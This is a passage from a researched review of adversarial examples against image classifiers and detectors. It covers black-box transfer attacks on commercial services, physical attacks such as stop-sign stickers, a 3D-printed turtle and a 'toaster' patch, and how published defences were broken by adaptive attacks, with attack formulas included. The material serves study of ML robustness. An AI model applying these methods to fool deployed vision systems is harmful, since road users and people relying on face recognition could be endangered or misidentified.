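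Overfitting is a weaker explanation. If perturbations exploited only accidental details of the training images, a second network could not have learned from them how to label new ones. The two ideas also lead to different advice. Tanay and Griffin hoped that better regularization might remove adversarial examples from deep networks. Stevinson and colleagues found that strong weight decay, a common form of regularization, reduced the effective dimensions of a vision transformer's features from 29 to 6. The correlation between the side effects of attacks and those predicted from interference then rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They infer that such regularization can make this kind of weakness worse.

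Researchers today mainly disagree about whether the fragility lies in the images or in the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it, whichever network uses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. Gorton and Lewis use this second view to reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They think the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, and that a second network can still learn from these combinations.

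A direct test would be to reduce superposition in a real image classifier without changing its training images, and measure whether attacks became harder. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. Stevinson and colleagues came closest when they gave their vision transformers ten dimensions for ten classes. The last layer then had little interference, but attacks still succeeded, so either the earlier layers still have interference or something else also makes the classifiers vulnerable.

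## Do altered images fool unseen models and cameras?

In most experiments before 2016, researchers had a copy of the network they attacked and fed the altered pixel values directly into it. An attacker outside the laboratory usually doesn't have a copy, and may only be able to hold something up to a camera. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested whether adversarial examples still worked under those conditions.

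### Training a substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a network they could reach only over the internet. An online service called MetaMind let customers upload labelled data, automatically trained a network on it, and returned a label for any input they sent. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits. The resulting network was 94.97 percent accurate, and they knew nothing about its design or weights.

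They relied on transfer, which meant training a substitute network of their own and attacking that. The substitute had to learn from images with MetaMind's labels, and sending random noise for labelling did not work. They therefore started with 150 ordinary digits, had MetaMind label them, and trained a first, rough substitute. From each image x they then made a new one,

x + λ sign(∇ₓF(x)),

where F(x) is the substitute's score for the label that MetaMind gave x, and the step size λ was 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes quickly, so MetaMind's labels for them help to locate the boundaries between digits. Each round of this doubled the number of images. After six rounds, the substitute labelled only 81.2 percent of test digits correctly, but it did not need to be a good classifier, only to have boundaries in similar places.

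The researchers then altered 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method, using the substitute's gradients and ε = 0.3. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24 percent of them. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, rather than from MNIST digits, the network mislabelled 78.72 percent.

The same method worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19 percent of the altered digits and Google's mislabelled 88.94 percent. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), extended the attack to cases where the substitute and target are different kinds of model, including support vector machines and decision trees.

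In all three cases, the researchers attacked a digit classifier they had trained themselves through their own accounts, not one of the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made image classifier. Amazon's model was a simple one, a form of logistic regression. Both it and Google's classifier already got about 8 percent of unaltered digits wrong. The changes of 0.3 were also larger than the changes of 0.25 made to MNIST digits in 2014, which were plainly visible.

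### Several models at once

Photographs are a harder test than digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took five networks trained on ImageNet and 100 pictures that all five labelled correctly. They altered the pictures to make one network give any wrong label, then showed them to the other four. These mislabelled between 61 and 95 percent of the pictures, depending on which network the pictures were altered to fool and which one was tested.

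But targeted attacks, which make a network give a picture a particular wrong label, rarely worked on a second network. Even for the best pair of networks, the second gave the altered picture the same wrong label only 4 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues guessed that a picture that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another one. They therefore searched for a picture x* that minimizes

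−log(α₁J₁(x*) + α₂J₂(x*) + … + αₖJₖ(x*)),

where Jᵢ(x*) is the confidence of network i in the chosen label and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They used four of the networks for the search and kept the fifth for the test. The fifth network now gave the chosen label to between 11 and 46 percent of the pictures. When any wrong label would do, it labelled at most 6 percent correctly.

Attacks that transferred to other networks needed larger perturbations. The typical change per pixel value was about 17 for untargeted attacks and 30 for targeted ones, on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with less than 2 in the 2013 experiments on AlexNet. Liu and colleagues also made perturbations that small, which fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well.

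They then tried Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier. This was a stricter test than Papernot's, because the company had chosen the training data, the type of model and the labels, and the researchers knew none of them. They also didn't query Clarifai to build a substitute, but submitted pictures they had made for other networks. Clarifai had labelled all 100 originals correctly. Of the altered pictures made with four networks and a chosen label, 76 percent got labels unrelated to the original content, and 18 percent got labels close to the chosen one. For pictures made with a single network, the figures were 57 and 2 percent. The 18 percent is a rough figure, because the researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close. In one case, they had altered a picture of rose hips so that networks would label it "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and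 "temple".

The study also complicates the 2014 explanation of transfer, that different networks are fooled by the same images because they learn similar weights. For most pictures, the five networks' gradients, which give the direction that most quickly changes each network's output, were almost at right angles to each other. But when Liu and colleagues mapped the labels around one picture along two directions, the regions where the networks still gave the correct label had closely matching borders. Networks can therefore have similar boundaries even when their gradients point in different directions.

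### Photographs of printed pictures

Printing a picture and photographing it changes every pixel value a little, which might erase a small perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* with an office printer and a Nexus 5x phone. They took the photographs by hand in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. A program used codes printed in the corners of each page to crop out the pictures and restore their original shape and size, then passed them to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights the researchers knew.

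They compared three attacks, starting with the fast gradient sign method. The second, the basic iterative method, repeats the fast method, changing pixel values by 1 at a time on a scale from 0 to 255 and keeping each within ε of its original value. The third takes the same small steps toward the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, so a picture of a dog might be labelled an airplane instead of another breed of dog. The table gives the share of pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly with ε = 16. Each row uses its own random sample of 102 pictures, so the rates for unaltered pictures differ too.

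| Attack | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, original file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The fast method, the crudest of the attacks, held up best when its images were printed and photographed. Its overall result barely changed, while the least-likely-label attack, nearly perfect on the original files, lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods depend on finer patterns, which a printer and camera are more likely to destroy. In separate tests on a computer, changing brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression had more.

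The size of the perturbation also mattered. With ε = 2, the classifier correctly labelled 54.5 percent of the photographed pictures altered by the fast attack, compared with 65.7 percent of the unaltered ones. Even when the classifier mislabelled an altered picture with high confidence on the computer, the error did not always survive printing. The researchers selected pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly, with high confidence, after it. When these were printed and photographed, only 5.1 percent regained their correct label for the fast attack with ε = 16, but 87.5 percent did for the least-likely-label attack.

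Kurakin and colleagues also held some printouts in front of a phone running a demonstration app that used a different network. The app recognised an unaltered picture of a washing machine but mislabelled altered versions. This test combined an unseen model with a camera, but it was a demonstration with no reported success rate.

Simple attacks did worse in a later experiment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports tests on six printed pictures, with perturbation limits from 2 to 16, photographed with an iPhone. Printing destroyed the perturbations from the fast method and from an iterative one, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack used the classifier's outputs on the photographed printouts, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the 2016 survival rates depended on the equipment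 and pictures used, and that attackers do better when they account for printing.

### Patterned spectacle frames

In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition program or pass for someone else. Kurakin's group had changed every pixel slightly, while Sharif's changed only the pixels on the frames, but by any amount. They planned for printing and photography by searching for one pattern that worked on a whole set of photographs of the wearer, and by using only colours that the printer could reproduce accurately. In most of the tests they had full knowledge of the program.

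Boing Boing (2016), a technology and culture site, reported that the program identified a white man wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich "with 87.87% accuracy", which presumably means that it gave her name for that share of the images. The frames had to be tailored to one particular face, and the wearer looked straight into the camera, with little variation in distance or light. These conditions are close to those in which a person unlocks a door or a phone with their face, but not to those in which a passer-by is filmed by a street camera.

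### The dispute about moving cars

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that existing physical attacks were largely harmless to self-driving cars because a car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles. A perturbation might work from one distance, but the car would recognise the sign from others and could take a majority vote over its video frames.

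They tested YOLO, a detector that had learned to find stop signs, among other things. A detector finds and labels the separate objects in a scene, whereas a classifier gives one label to a whole picture. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window and cut the signs out of the first 100. They altered these cutouts with three attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the printouts from two distances. To give the attacks a good chance, they set a very large limit on the changes, 51 on the scale from 0 to 255 for the fast method. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

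| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the two stronger attacks cut the detection rate by about half. None of the three had any effect at a metre and a half, but YOLO already missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent.

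Another of their results fits the argument badly. They altered signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier and showed the printouts to YOLO. Signs altered with the fast method lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67 to 47 percent at the shorter distance and from 30 to 7 percent at the longer one. These perturbations were coarser and easier to see from farther away. Distance therefore doesn't weaken every perturbation, and Lu and colleagues themselves said that each works best at a particular distance.

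They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames per second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one drive it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They gave no overall rate for this test and conceded that their attack was not ideal, since it wasted effort changing parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs.

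They called the experiment preliminary in their conclusion, which was less confident than their title. They ended by asking whether anyone could construct an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, the phenomenon might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

OpenAI replied within about a week. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post dated 17 July 2017, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2 percent restored the label "tabby cat". He then presented an altered cat picture that kept its wrong label at every scale he had designed it for, and another that also withstood random rotation, shifting and noise.

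This answered the question at the end of Lu's paper but did not address the claim about cars. OpenAI's cat was a digital image, a computer generated the different views of it, and Athalye knew the weights of the classifier he was attacking. The post reported no tests with a detector, a printed sign or a moving camera.

### Optimizing over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method in full and called it Expectation Over Transformation. Given an image x and a target label y, the method considers a whole range of transformations t, such as turning, enlarging or darkening the image, and looks for the altered image x′ that maximizes

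E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

The symbol E stands for the average over random transformations. The first term is high when the classifier favours the chosen label in most of the transformed views. The second term penalizes visible changes. In it, d measures the difference in colour between the altered and original views, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the program draws a new random sample of transformations, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient, so it does not favour changes that help in one view but hurt in the others.

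For solid objects, the attacker controls the pattern of colours on the surface, and the transformation is the whole process that turns this pattern into a photograph. From a given viewpoint, each pixel in a computer rendering of the object is a weighted sum of surface colours, plus a constant. The program can therefore calculate how changing the surface colours would change the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues added random lighting and camera noise, as well as colour errors to allow for the inaccuracy of 3D printers.

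They ran these tests on Inception v3, using full knowledge of its weights and choosing the target labels at random. For 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the target label to an average of 96.4 percent of the random views. For 200 computer-rendered objects, the average was 83.4 percent. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them and moving them up and down.

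| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball.

The turtle, which later made headlines, is strong evidence that changing the viewpoint does not by itself protect a classifier. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the announcement by the researchers' group, labsix, slightly overstates the results in promising success "no matter how the objects are looked at", since two in five photographs of the baseball did not get the intended label. An attacker also needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range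 of views, and Athalye and colleagues say that some of theirs are noticeable. They did not report whether the turtle fooled any classifier other than the one it was designed for.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, returned to road signs. They also averaged over many views, but included real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles because they thought simulated transformations might miss some physical effects. A mask confined the perturbation to a few patches on the sign. They placed the patches where the sign had proved most vulnerable in a preliminary attack, and shaped them to resemble graffiti, which people are used to ignoring. Another term in the formula penalized colours that a printer can't reproduce.

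The researchers built both target classifiers themselves and had full access to their inner workings. One distinguished 17 common American road signs with 91 percent accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, was 95.7 percent accurate.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A classifier trained on American road signs read it as "Speed Limit 45" every time. Different stickers, designed to make a classifier trained on German signs see "Speed Limit 80", succeeded in 80 percent of photographs. Stickers spelling "love" and "hate" around the word "stop" fooled the American classifier in two thirds of the photographs.

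For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed the sign as they drove toward it from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles an hour. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and gave it to the classifier. The American classifier returned the target label for 84.8 percent of the frames, and the German one for 87.5 percent. It recognised the sign without stickers in every frame.

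The car in this experiment did not drive itself or respond to the classifiers' output. The researchers also cropped the pictures by hand, while a self-driving car first has to find the sign in the scene. When they cropped the pictures roughly at random, keeping most of the sign visible, the rates at which the classifiers gave the intended wrong label fell to 70 and 60 percent. The rates for any wrong label were still 90 and 100 percent. The experiment therefore shows that an attack on a classifier can work despite a moving camera, but it doesn't show that a self-driving car would have run the stop sign.

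Lu's group focused on the difference between classifiers and detectors. In October 2017 they published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, using data that Eykholt's group had shared with them. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they showed that the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time.

In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had since fooled YOLO and another standard detector, Faster RCNN, with both digital video and physical objects. They needed large perturbations, and they still considered detectors much harder to fool than classifiers, because a detector has to find an object before labelling it. In the same month, Eykholt's group described an extension of their sticker attack that worked on YOLO.

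By the end of 2017, both sides had shown that physical attacks on detectors were possible. It was still unclear how much danger this posed to traffic, since a detector is only one part of a car and tests on commercial cars came later. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) still describe adversarial examples as a huge risk for automated driving.

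### A patch for any scene

The turtle and stop sign attacks required altering the object being classified. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead designed a printed sticker that an attacker could place next to any object. They did not try to hide the sticker. They argued that an attacker may not care whether people notice it, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who does see it may take it for art.

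To make the patch, they used Athalye's method but averaged over a wider range of conditions. At each step, the program pasted the patch onto different photographs, in random positions, sizes and orientations, and adjusted it to raise the classifier's confidence in "toaster". This kept the patch's effect from depending on what else was in the picture. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

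Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way such classifiers learn. A photograph may show several things, but its training label names only one, so the network learns to look for the most prominent object. To the network, the patch is more prominent than a real toaster. In their tests, a photograph of a real toaster, the same size as the patch, was much less effective. They expected a detector, which labels objects separately, to report a toaster where the patch was and still find the banana.

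For each patch size, they measured success by digitally inserting patches into 400 random ImageNet pictures. A patch made with five networks worked on all five, and one made with four of them also worked on the fifth, although it had to be larger than an attack on a single known picture would require. They could also disguise the patch as a tie-dyed peace sign without making it much less effective.

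There is less physical evidence, mainly the banana photograph and a video, with no success rates. The researchers advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright for best results. They also tried the printed patch on Demitasse, another developer's phone app, whose classifier they had not used to make the patch. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

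## Why did most defences fail?

Most defences failed because they only made adversarial examples harder to find, and their designers tested them with attacks too weak to find the examples that remained. Since about 2015, researchers have repeatedly announced defences that other groups broke soon afterwards.

Meanwhile, the number of papers grew quickly. In 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 from the previous two years. A reading list that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) last updated in November 2019 mentions more than 1,000. Carlini also kept a running list of every paper on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at the university has continued the list with a program trained to recognise similar papers, and had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026. Many of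 the new entries concern language models or tampering with training data, so the total overstates the work on images.

Few outsiders check whether a published defence works. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that might be about defences. They kept the 211 that definitely proposed one, had public code and differed enough from each other. They spent a few hours on each but got the code running for only 46, mostly because the software was outdated or poorly documented. Researchers also have little reason to make the effort, because breaking a single defence doesn't usually count as a contribution. Papers on attacks therefore tend to break eight or more at once.

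### Hiding the gradient

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for a family of failed defences. In its 2017 post, OpenAI explains the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 99.9 percent for "airplane" and 0.1 percent for "cat". A tiny change to the picture changes these numbers slightly, so an attacker can see how to make "cat" more probable. The defender then sets the program to return only the most likely label. A tiny change no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker doesn't know how to change the picture.

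However, the classifier still labels the same pictures as cats, so the boundary between the two labels hasn't moved and the airplane picture is as close to it as ever. The attacker only needs another way to find the nearest point on the other side. One way is to train a substitute model that has a useful gradient, attack that, and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the original model. Another is to replace the part of the defence that hides the gradient with a smooth approximation.

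Nobody would seriously propose this defence, but training can produce something similar by accident, as it did in Biggio and colleagues' PDF detectors in 2013. According to OpenAI, the two leading defences of early 2017, adversarial training and defensive distillation, also masked gradients unintentionally. Examples made for another model often fooled the defended networks when a direct attack failed, which is suspicious because a direct attack uses more information and should do better.

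### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and others proposed defensive distillation in 2015, and it appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. It changes the softmax formula, which turns a classifier's raw scores into confidences, by dividing every score by a constant T, called the temperature. With scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the confidence in label i becomes

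e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …).

A high temperature makes the confidences more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its confidences for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those confidences at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use. Researchers hoped that a label such as "80 percent seven, 20 percent one" would teach the second network more than a plain "seven", and so prevent the overfitting that some blamed for adversarial examples.

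*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives a more mundane reason why attacks failed. Because training divided the scores by 100, the second network learned to produce scores about 100 times as large. In the Stanford lecture's example, scores of 3.2 and 5.1 led to confidences of 0.13 and 0.87. With scores of 320 and 510, the lower confidence would be less than 10⁻⁸², which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to 0. The gradient also rounds to 0, so an attack that follows it cannot start. The classifier still returns the same label, because 510 is still the larger score.

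In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner reversed the effect by shrinking the scores before they reached the softmax formula. With two other small changes to a standard attack, they got a distilled network to give handwritten digits a chosen wrong label 96.4 percent of the time, changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. The same month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Both results can be true, since a defence may stop one attack and fail against another. Carlini and Wagner also found that the fast method kept failing even after they shrank the scores, and could not explain why.

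In August they followed with three new attacks, which replaced the usual loss with a measure that doesn't go flat. All three succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. Distillation did make larger changes necessary. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 0.33 to 0.60. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is a typical change of about 3 per colour value instead of 1.5, which is still very hard to see.

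### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, researchers commonly tested defences with attacks that take many gradient steps, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. They found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits each paper had set.

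Several of the defences process an image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG file. Call this step g and the classifier f. Compression involves rounding, so g has no useful gradient, and neither does the combination f(g(x)). But the processed image looks almost the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x. An attacker can therefore treat g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

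∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the point g(x).

The attack still runs each image through g to get the classifier's real output, and ignores g only when calculating the direction of the next step. Each step is slightly off, so the attack may need more of them. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It also works for other processing steps without a useful gradient, if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly.

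Some defences make random changes, such as resizing the image by a random amount, so that a gradient computed for one random choice is misleading for the next. Against these defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, as Athalye's group had done for the 3D-printed turtle. Other defences pass the image through a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can get around this by using an approximation or by searching over a different set of variables. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the new attacks.

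| Defence | What it does | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of 1s and 0s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbouring ones | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
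| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on strong examples made for the current network | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

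The rows don't form a ranking, because the images and the permitted perturbations differ. The paper introducing the second method also said it was meant as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. But for several of the others, accuracy fell far below the published figure. The best input transformations had kept accuracy above 60 percent in their original tests, and PixelDefend had kept it at 46 percent. The paper on the randomization defence had reported 32.8 percent under its strongest attack. It had dismissed an attack that considers many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but essentially that attack brought accuracy to zero.

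Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made networks easier to attack. Its designers reported 80 percent accuracy under attack for the combination. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack and reduced this to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on examples from a weaker attack and had not learned to resist the stronger one.

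In the published results, examples transferred from another network had lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67 percent, while a direct attack with full knowledge had lowered it only to 80 percent. Athalye and colleagues list a transferred attack beating a direct one among several signs of a hidden gradient. Other signs are that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, that random guessing finds adversarial examples when a gradient search doesn't, and that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because it could replace the image with a picture of something else.

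### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues recommended that every designer try an adaptive attack, one devised with full knowledge of the finished defence. A single successful method is enough to break a defence, so the failure of a list of standard attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

Researchers increasingly followed this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way. Their attacks got around every defence and greatly reduced its accuracy, in most cases leaving the classifier no better than an undefended one. All but one of the groups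 behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group had not replied to the first message.

This time the attackers needed no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defences with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, but had not adjusted it to their own. Others had built attacks more complicated than necessary, which made it hard to tell why the attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues kept theirs as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent and put most of their effort into choosing which quantity to maximize. They found that some designers had chosen a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack any closer to success, so even a perfect search would have failed.

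One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make the gradient useless to attackers. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output can change abruptly, and the gradient at any one point doesn't show how the output will change nearby. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for functions like this, attacks that only compare a model's outputs for different images can work better than attacks that use its gradient.

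Several other defences were meant to detect and reject adversarial examples. But an attacker can, for example, alter a picture of a dog until one of the network's inner layers responds to it in nearly the same way as to an ordinary picture of a cat. A detector that relies on those responses is then unlikely to reject the altered picture.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also didn't conclude that the ideas were worthless, since some version of them might still help. But their results are strong evidence that the testing was inadequate. Independent reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers, and the test meant to prevent another round of broken defences had failed to reveal the problem in each.

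### What held up

Adversarial training was the main exception. The version that survived the 2018 study came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Madry and colleagues looked instead for the weights

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The inner part, the maximum, is the attacker's task. For an image x with the correct label y, it finds the permitted perturbation δ that gives the current network the highest loss ℓ. E is the average over all the training images. The outer part, the minimum, is the defender's task, which is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible.

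Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. It is nearly the same as Kurakin's basic iterative method, but starts from a random point within the permitted range. At each training step, the defender runs this attack on a batch of images and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly.

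The first trials of adversarial training in 2013 and 2014 had the same aim, and the 2014 version used the one-step fast gradient sign method. A network can do well in one-step training without becoming robust if it learns a gradient that points the wrong way. One step then leads to an image the network classifies correctly, even though images it would misclassify remain nearby. Such a gradient is much less likely to defeat an attack that takes many steps from a random start. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of a hidden gradient in Madry's network, and their attacks did not reduce its accuracy below the level its designers had claimed. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks that would have revealed one.

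Even so, adversarial training gives limited protection. The network classified only 47 percent of the attacked pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues add that researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against perturbations limited by the L-infinity norm gives little protection against other kinds. Tramèr and colleagues found that several later defences that built on adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their designers had trained them with weaker attacks.

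A few defences come with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation of a given image within a stated limit can change the classifier's label. Attacks can only establish an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a failed attack proves nothing, whereas a certificate rules out even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Such proofs are much harder to obtain, and each holds only for its own norm and limit.

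### Scores on the standard benchmark

Researchers now usually compare defences using RobustBench, a public ranking started in 2020. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, some of which use gradients and some of which don't. A fixed test can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence, so the ranking's organizers also accept results from stronger or adaptive attacks. Some of the ranked models have certificates, but for most the evidence of robustness comes from tests.

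Its best-known category uses CIFAR-10 pictures and the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. When they presented it in 2024, it labelled about 94 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and about 74 percent under attack. They also showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled the network, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off at about 90 percent. Some of the pictures no longer clearly matched their labels, so a score of 100 percent may be impossible.

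The gap is similar for ImageNet photographs, where the attacker's changes may be only half as large. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that a leading model, MeanSparse Swin-L, labels 78.8 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and 62.12 percent under attack. Its comparison of robust models with ordinary ones of the same design found that adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by more than 25 points from the 47 percent of the adversarially trained network of 2018. But the attacker in these tests may make only small changes of one specified kind, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 answers are still wrong.

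### Impossible results

Leading conferences continued to accept defences whose tests had serious flaws. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes one accepted by a top computer-security conference. The defence paper reported more than 60 percent accuracy on MNIST digits when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

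No classifier can do this. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same plain grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, and with ten kinds of digit in roughly equal numbers, it will be right about 10 percent of the time. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94 percent) than without one (83 percent). The explanation given was that the defence removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that, in that case, returning the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than those used in the paper.

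He found that their test used the approximate gradient from 2018 where the real one would have worked better. Changing one line of code reduced the accuracy to 0 percent. The authors told him that their released code was incomplete and sent a new version, with a component that the paper had not mentioned. This version rounded numbers in a way that hid the gradient, and the test did not use the approximation where the attack now needed it. Another one-line change broke the defence. In May 2024 the authors sent a third version with far more extensive changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

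A paper at the same conference a year earlier had reported results for changes of up to 2.5 per pixel, even though a pixel can change by at most 1 on the scale it used. Carlini, who says he has broken more than 30 published defences, suspects that reviewers accept such papers because they don't realise how hard the problem is. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence at a top security conference before he did.

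Carlini also worried that researchers were still making basic mistakes on a simplified problem while machine learning had moved into real products. Rando and colleagues raised the same concern in 2025, arguing that the less clearly defined problems of language models are harder to solve and even harder to evaluate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms that need little computation break image defences far more reliably than people can, an advantage researchers lose when they turn to language models.

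### Breaking defences with AI agents

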